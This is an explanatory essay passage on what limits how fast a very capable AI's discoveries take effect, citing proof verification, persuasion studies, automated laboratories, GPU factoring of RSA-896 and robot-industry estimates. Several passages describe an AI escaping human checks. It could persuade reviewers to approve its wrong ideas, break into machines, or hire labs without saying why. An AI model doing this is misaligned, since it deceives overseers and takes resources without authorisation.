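Quanta Magazine gives an example of how checking by computer can help with a human proof. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which says that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had some problems, and the corrected argument ran to more than 500 pages, which is a lot for anyone to check. A computer verified the proof in November 2026.

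Translating a proof into formal language used to take experts a long time, and AI did it badly until recently. In May 2026 researchers at Meta released formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but these versions were full of errors. In September Anthropic's AI agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

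Mathematicians now accept some AI results within days. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture concerns linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under many constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply a set of shops. The possible plans form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and the best one is at a corner. The widely used simplex method moves along the edges from corner to corner. According to the conjecture, the number of edges in the shortest route between any two corners grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions.

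OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November 2026. Four days later, Gil Kalai, who had led an online collaboration on the conjecture in 2010, treated the question as settled in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). Huiberts accepted the disproof without having looked at it, because it came with a Lean certificate (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

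In October the computer scientist Lance Fortnow had reacted similarly to a disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, which proposed a minimum time for a computer to solve certain logic problems. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he wrote that he had not verified the proof but it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false.

Disbelief was hardly an obstacle in these cases, but mathematicians still had to do some work to understand the results. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali wrote simpler proofs of the October result, and Kalai's colleague Jesús De Loera planned a seminar on the new work in linear programming.

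The Hirsch result was accepted, but Huiberts expects it to have little practical effect. The smallest example the proof constructs seems to have 10^(10^19) dimensions, and software based on the simplex method uses tricks that the conjecture doesn't cover.

A computer also cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author says it means. Suppose somebody formalised the Goldbach conjecture but defined "prime" to include 1. A proof could then pass every check without establishing the conjecture. A person has to compare the definitions with the ones mathematicians normally use.

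This became a problem when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) dates the announcement to the last week of October. A committee of five experts then examined the work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported on 3 November that they were checking the definitions and the statement of the problem, and on 9 November that they were putting the proof online. The headline of Lausson (2026), *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, describes weeks of frustration among mathematicians, who had been waiting to see the proof.

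By 25 November the committee had finished checking OpenAI's first submission. Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem had initially been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stricter tests, which the construction passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relied on.

The process took about a month, far less time than earlier discoveries stalled. It also showed that experts could still use their judgement to catch a real problem, because the formal theorem alone would not have been enough.

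The same question arose on a larger scale when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42 percent came with complete Lean certificates. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

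Because a program can check a mathematical proof, an AI can know that a theorem is true, and use it in its own calculations, before any mathematician has read the proof. Few other fields allow this. No program could have checked in 1984 whether a bacterium causes ulcers, because the answer depended on what happens in people's stomachs.

### Software flaws and software releases

Software is easier to test than a theory of disease, but AI's work on it often doesn't have much effect until other people respond. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which had examined Anthropic's public list of software flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the programs'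 maintainers.

The maintainers may have believed most of these reports, but they still had to reproduce each flaw, decide how serious it was, change the program and check that the change broke nothing else. Users then had to install the new version. The share of flaws fixed should rise as maintainers work through the reports, so the current count doesn't show how many they will eventually fix. A company that finds a flaw in software it runs only for itself can act more quickly, because it doesn't have to wait for anyone else.

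There is a similar gap in new software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If both figures applied to the same programmers, their releases per unit of coding activity would have fallen by more than half. Downloads did not keep pace with either coding activity or releases.

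The gap has several possible causes. Some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing, and programmers still had to test and combine the parts that were. Users also have limited time to try new programs, even good ones. This last cause is an audience problem, but the figures do not show how much of the gap it explains.

Release and download counts also miss private use. If an accountant uses AI to write a small program that saves an hour a week, and never shares it, neither count includes it. The figures are therefore better evidence that AI has had a limited effect through published software than that its overall effect has been limited.

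### Winning the audience over

An AI might also persuade a sceptical audience instead of acting without it. This approach still depends on having a receptive audience, but it can bring about rules and standards that private use of a discovery cannot.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments so far, covering 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, usually after a short conversation with a model that argued for it. A comparison group had no such conversation. The most persuasive version of the AI moved opinions by about 16 points on average. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, around 40 percent of the effect remained.

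Special training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or with claims that sounded like them. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

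Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model responded to each person's own reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and judged nearly all of them true, so an AI can change people's minds without misleading them.

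These experiments are good evidence that AI can shift public opinion, but they are less informative about the audiences that matter in most stalls. The participants had agreed to take part, and they reported their opinions without having to act on them. A gastroenterologist in 1985 had professional reasons for caution and wanted to see a treatment trial, which an AI's arguments could not have replaced. Of the four kinds of unreceptive audience, persuasion mainly helps with people who do not believe an idea. Overworked software maintainers might be completely convinced and still not have time to act.

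Persuasion could also make the audience less able to catch the AI's mistakes. In the example of 1,000 doubted ideas, the reviewers were useful because they rejected nine-tenths of the AI's wrong ideas but only half of its correct ones. If the AI persuaded them to approve half of its wrong ideas too, it would act on about 48 wrong ideas instead of 10, while the number of correct ideas it acted on would stay at 20.

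## Whether an AI can make up for missing evidence, tools and production capacity

An AI can use a theorem as soon as a program has checked the proof, but nobody can use a new antibiotic until somebody has tested and manufactured it. Testing and manufacturing involve a lot of thinking, which a very capable AI might do quickly, but they also involve a lot of work that takes time or equipment no matter how clever the people in charge are.

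### How much faster could research go?

The economist Benjamin Jones built a model to answer Amodei's question about what extra intelligence is worth when other things are scarce. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some for machines and some for people. "Machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The effect of better AI depends on three things:

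- the share of the tasks that AI and other machines perform
- how productive they are at those tasks
- the strength of the bottlenecks, meaning how badly one slow task holds up the rest.

If *r*(*j*) is the output at task *j*, the rate of progress is proportional to

R = [∫ *r*(*j*)^θ d*j*]^(1/θ),

where the integral runs over all the tasks. The bottleneck parameter θ determines what kind of average this is. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and a machine raises one of them to a million. If θ is 1, R is the ordinary average and rises to about 500,000. If θ is −1, R is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smaller value, and it rises only to about 2.

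Jones thinks −1 is about right. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ seemed to be negative in all of them and was about −1 in the median field. He adds that a computer takes a minute to run a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not sped up to match.

The model has a simple limit for unlimited machine intelligence. Let *s* be the share of research spending that goes on things other than labour. Let ρ be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do after AI has taken over the others. If machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, progress speeds up by a factor of

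[ρ(1 − *s*)]^((1 − θ)/θ).

When θ is −1, the exponent is −2. American and international statistics suggest that *s* is about a third. If AI takes over no further human tasks, ρ is 1 and the factor is (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

This number has an intuitive explanation. When θ is −1, a laboratory that divides its budget sensibly spends on each task in proportion to the delay that the task causes. Machine tasks take a third of the budget, so they also cause a third of the delay, and removing it makes progress 1.5 times faster. The laboratory can then spend the machine budget on people, which speeds up the remaining tasks by another 1.5 times. The other cases work the same way:

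| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Share of the original delay that remains | Progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All existing machine tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All existing machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All existing machine tasks and nine-tenths of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

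The last two figures are optimistic upper limits. They apply only if telescopes, centrifuges and laboratory buildings also become infinitely productive, which an AI cannot achieve by thinking. If AI can do only half of the existing machine tasks and nine-tenths of the human ones, the same arithmetic leaves 7/30 of the delay, and progress speeds up about 18 times instead of 225. Even if AI took over every human task, the equipment would limit the gain to 36 times. On these assumptions, physical equipment accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay as AI takes over more of the human tasks.

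Jones therefore expects a superintelligence to speed up some fields much more than others. It might enormously speed up pure mathematics and software design, which consist almost entirely of thinking, but only modestly speed up drug development and particle physics, which depend on experiments.

The exact figures are less reliable than this contrast. The estimate of θ comes from differences between people on research teams, not between machines. If θ were −1/2, the 2.25 would become about 3.4 and the 225 would become 3,375. Jones also holds the research budget and prices fixed, and calculates only the initial gain. For measures such as economic growth, he expects the longer-run gain to be smaller because further progress tends to get harder.

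The model also assumes that a laboratory can always speed up a task by spending more on it, which is too optimistic for a trial that has to follow patients for a year. The model is too pessimistic about some experiments because it treats the list of tasks as fixed, when a good researcher can sometimes find a way to skip one, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

### Evidence that already exists

Some conclusions are *latent* in existing data, meaning that someone could reach them by reasoning from observations others have already made. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described fish oil as making blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers go cold and numb. He connected the two findings, which hardly anyone had done before, and suggested fish oil as a treatment. In a small trial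 in 1989, it helped patients with the more common form of the syndrome.

An AI that has read the whole literature should be very good at finding connections like this. But Swanson's suggestion still needed the trial, because the papers showed only that fish oil might help.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratory tests of suggestions from a system of AI agents, also called Robin, built at the non-profit FutureHouse. The researchers asked Robin for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin searched the literature, proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. The researchers tested some of the drugs on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results, found that a drug blocking an enzyme called ROCK had worked, and suggested others of the same type. One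 of these, ripasudil, worked better. Doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma, another eye disease. Robin then proposed a follow-up experiment, which suggested that ripasudil increases the activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.

The whole project took only about two and a half months. It is good evidence that an AI can choose useful experiments in addition to reading about old ones, but weak evidence that ripasudil prevents blindness, because cells in a dish are very different from a patient's eye and macular degeneration develops over years. People also did all the physical work, and part of the answer was probably already implicit in earlier research on how drugs of this type affect the same kind of cell.

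If existing observations already imply the answer, an AI could find it about as quickly as it can read and think. If the necessary evidence hasn't been collected, the AI has to wait for new observations, though it may need fewer of them if it chooses them well.

### The dispute over data

A related dispute concerns the data an AI needs to learn skills such as running a factory. Present-day AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn a new job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that shortages of such data will slow rapid progress but not stop it. In this argument, AI will first become very good at AI research, which it can do inside a data centre, and will then design a learning method that needs no more examples than people do.

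Forethought expects that a learning method developed on computer tasks would also work in a factory, because learning methods transfer between subjects much better than the systems they produce. A program trained on chess is bad at Go, but the method behind AlphaZero produced programs that mastered both. The AI would still need some real examples of each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience. On this view, AI could learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of the breakthrough in learning.

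Forethought accepts that some data will become harder to get. AI companies currently collect skill that already exists in the world, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to construct better examples itself. This should be possible, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. Forethought guesses that such shortages would at most double the length of the period of rapid improvement.

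Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports an argument from Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, that better learning methods cannot help when the data do not exist yet. Some of the necessary knowledge, he says, is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera and narrating their work. He thinks this would take months, the first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and such problems would add several years to the process.

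Sceptics also point to self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers have to work carefully.

Forethought's estimate of four months counts only how much experience people could record. A thousand people might record 300 years of work in that time, but no recording would cover a five-year project from start to finish. An AI might learn from the recordings how to operate a machine, but much less about how to keep a factory profitable for a decade. The estimate also assumes that companies will share their data, which the essay calls the larger uncertainty. Reed's "several years" is a guess too, and he does not explain why the early failures would take so long to fix. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Forethought expects a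 delay of months to a year or so and Reed expects a delay of some years.

The dispute also doesn't resolve the second problem of evidence. An AI with every skill of a medical researcher would still not know whether an untested drug works. Transformer reports that both sides mostly agree about this, and gives the example of an AI that might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. A blood test that predicted lifespan would shorten the wait, but somebody would first have to show that its predictions were accurate.

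### Designing and running instruments

AI can already design scientific instruments that physicists had not thought of. Existing gravitational wave detectors compare laser beams that travel along two long arms to measure the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes produce. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used a program to search a huge range of arrangements of lasers and mirrors for the most sensitive ones. In simulations, some of its designs could survey up to 50 times the volume of space that the best human designs could, which means they could detect events up to about 3.7 times as far away.

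Nobody has built any of these detectors. Construction of LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves, began in 1994, and the first detection came in 2015. A better design doesn't make it faster to dig tunnels or polish mirrors, though it might avoid a round of upgrades.

An automated laboratory lets an AI use existing instruments faster. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California has robots that mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. Software interprets the X-ray patterns and chooses the next recipe. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days of continuous work.

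Other chemists soon disputed the result. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The software had often misread the X-ray patterns. Many of the products were probably known compounds in which different metals are scattered at random among the same positions, whereas the A-Lab's targets had the same metals in a regular order.

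In this case the robots seem to have done the physical work well enough, but the interpretation was weak, and a better AI could improve that. The case also shows that a fast laboratory can produce wrong results faster than people can check them if the data are interpreted poorly.

A more recent example relied less on difficult interpretation. In February 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*, that its model had designed experiments to make proteins cheaply in a mixture of chemicals taken from cells. An automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a fluorescent protein by 40 percent. This was only one protein, and people still had to prepare and load the chemicals.

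The laboratory could try thousands of mixtures at once, but the AI had to wait for each round to finish before planning the next. More robots would have allowed more mixtures per round, but the proteins would not have formed any faster. Automated laboratories are therefore most useful when testing an idea takes many short experiments rather than one long one.

### Using plant that already exists

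An AI that lacks production capacity could use existing machines better, hire people or build new facilities. The first is the quickest, and a recent example comes from code-breaking.

RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of *factoring* a large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make it. In 1991 the company RSA challenged people to factor a list of such numbers. Anyone can check an answer in seconds by dividing. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s how to factor numbers of this size, with a method called the number field sieve, but they lacked enough affordable computing power.

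| Number | Size | Date of factoring | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | About 2,700 years of work by one processor core |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | Roughly three times as much as RSA-250, by one expert's estimate |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | About 30 years of work by one graphics chip (GPU) |

The 2020 record took tens of thousands of machines a few months, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog. It stood for more than six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260. The estimate of RSA-260's difficulty comes from Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, whom Hall interviewed the next day for *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. Hall wrote that Lu seemed not to have used AI, but mentioned conflicting reports about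 Devin, Cognition's AI. A later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credits GPUs and AI agents.

Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Claude had adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The calculation used thirty GPU-years in ten days, so about 1,100 GPUs were working on average. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a longer version of Weis's post, says that up to 2,048 GPUs ran the work as a low-priority job between their normal tasks.

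The factoring of RSA-896 is a clear case of an AI ending a shortage of capacity by making spare machines usable, so nobody had to build anything. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) mentions idle GPUs in its description of the record, and *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that the advance came from coordinating computers, with no new algorithm. Better chips since 2020 also helped.

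The method soon reaches a limit, though. The work of factoring a number N with the number field sieve grows roughly in proportion to

exp[1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)].

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard as RSA-896, so Weis's machines would need about 300 days. Many organisations could manage that. A 2,048-bit number, the usual size today, is about 35 billion times as hard as RSA-896, which agrees with the figure in *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks such attacks. At the rate of the September calculation, factoring it would take about a trillion GPUs working for a year, far more than idle equipment could supply.

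A better method could reduce the resources needed, and AI may help find one. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits remained secure. Rumours spread in late November that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor large numbers, but Newsroom America found no evidence for them.

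Computers are easier to redirect than most factories, because the same GPU can train an AI and factor numbers on the same day. American firms could use their experience with acid-making moulds to produce penicillin, but they still needed new tanks. Weis also worked for the company whose machines he used, whereas an AI acting alone would have to rent the machines, get permission to use them or break into them.

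### Hiring and directing people

An AI with money could also hire people to do physical work. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how much output could rise if AI directed human workers. They imagine manual workers wearing cameras and microphones while an AI watches and advises each of them.

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three possible gains in output. Average workers might produce about twice as much if they worked as well as the best ones. The average firm might produce about three times as much if AI planned its work as well as the best firms plan theirs. The number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. The product is 12, which they round to about ten.

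The threefold gain looks the least secure. Good firms often have better machines, suppliers and locations as well as better plans, and an AI could not give every firm all of these at once. Davidson and Hadshar make some allowance for equipment, but their comparison still measures differences between firms, not the effect of advice. The plan also needs a fairly receptive audience, because workers would have to accept constant surveillance and follow instructions from a machine. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident in it than in their usual work.

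Hiring people is much easier on a smaller scale. An AI could pay a commercial laboratory to run an experiment without telling the staff why it wanted the result. Robin's researchers had to agree to test its suggestions, but a contract laboratory would mostly care that the work was legal and paid for.

Even a reliable tenfold gain would end only some shortages. It might be enough for a product that is slightly too expensive, but American penicillin output rose nearly 80-fold in 1944 alone, an increase that adding workers and bedpans could not have achieved.

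### Building new plant

After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical work and build more robots. They calculate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

The first calculation uses American manufacturers, which each year add value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machinery. If they put all of it into more buildings and machinery, their stock of both would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

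The second estimate starts from a single robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average worker, could do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the new robot factories would take longer than that to build, since a factory normally takes one or two years. Allowing for this, and for cheaper thinking by AI, Davidson and Hadshar again arrive at about a year for the first doubling, though they conclude in one appendix that it would take "a few years".

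They also expect growth to accelerate as robot makers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in their number, ten doublings would turn 100,000 robots into about 100 million in a little over five years. If the first doubling took three years, the same growth would take about 16 years. The early doublings take up most of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on how long the first one takes, which is uncertain.

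A later estimate supports the shorter time. In an interview with Forethought, the physicist Damon Binder uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a whole economy could copy itself if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation. His method is better than a calculation from factories alone because it includes the mines and power stations that supply them.

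Both estimates assume that the builders already know how to make everything they need. They may not, since new generations of the chip-printing machines that Adner and Kapoor studied often took twice as long as planned, even with plenty of money. An average over a whole economy can also hide one component that is much slower to make than the rest.

### How long the delay might last

China's shortage of AI chips suggests how long the lack of such a component can hold an industry back. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than its American rival Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use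 more energy for the same work.

If the capacity of China's largest AI data center doubled every year, it would need nearly four years to match the current capacity of Colossus 2. Disbelief and lack of money don't explain this gap well, because the Chinese government and Chinese companies want AI chips badly and have spent heavily on them. But export controls prevent Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only one company, in the Netherlands, makes. An AI might help Chinese engineers develop their own machines sooner, but they would still have to build and test them.

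Evidence for a new drug can take a long time to gather even when factories are not the problem. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both a target in the body and a drug, rentosertib, for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to naming the drug, finishing in early 2021. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) then reported a trial in 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among those on a placebo.

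That was encouraging, but the groups were too small and the trial too short to show that the drug works. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient in a larger, Phase 3 trial had received the drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken ten or eleven years. The AI's part took 18 months, so an AI that found the drug instantly would have shortened the process by only about a seventh. An AI could save more time across many drugs if it chose better candidates, because most fail in trials and each failure wastes years.

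Missing capacity therefore usually delays a very capable AI rather than stopping it. The delay may be only days or weeks if suitable machines are idle and the AI can get access to them. A new factory of a familiar kind takes a year or two. A new industry, or a component that only one company can make, probably takes several years, and a drug that needs long trials takes about a decade under present rules. Each estimate covers one obstacle. When there are several, the latest-arrival rule means that an AI that removes the longest delay saves only the difference between it and the next longest.

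A shortage of production capacity stops an AI instead of just delaying it when the known method needs more equipment than anyone could build, as with the trillion GPUs needed to break a 2,048-bit key. More factories would not help, so the AI would need a better method.
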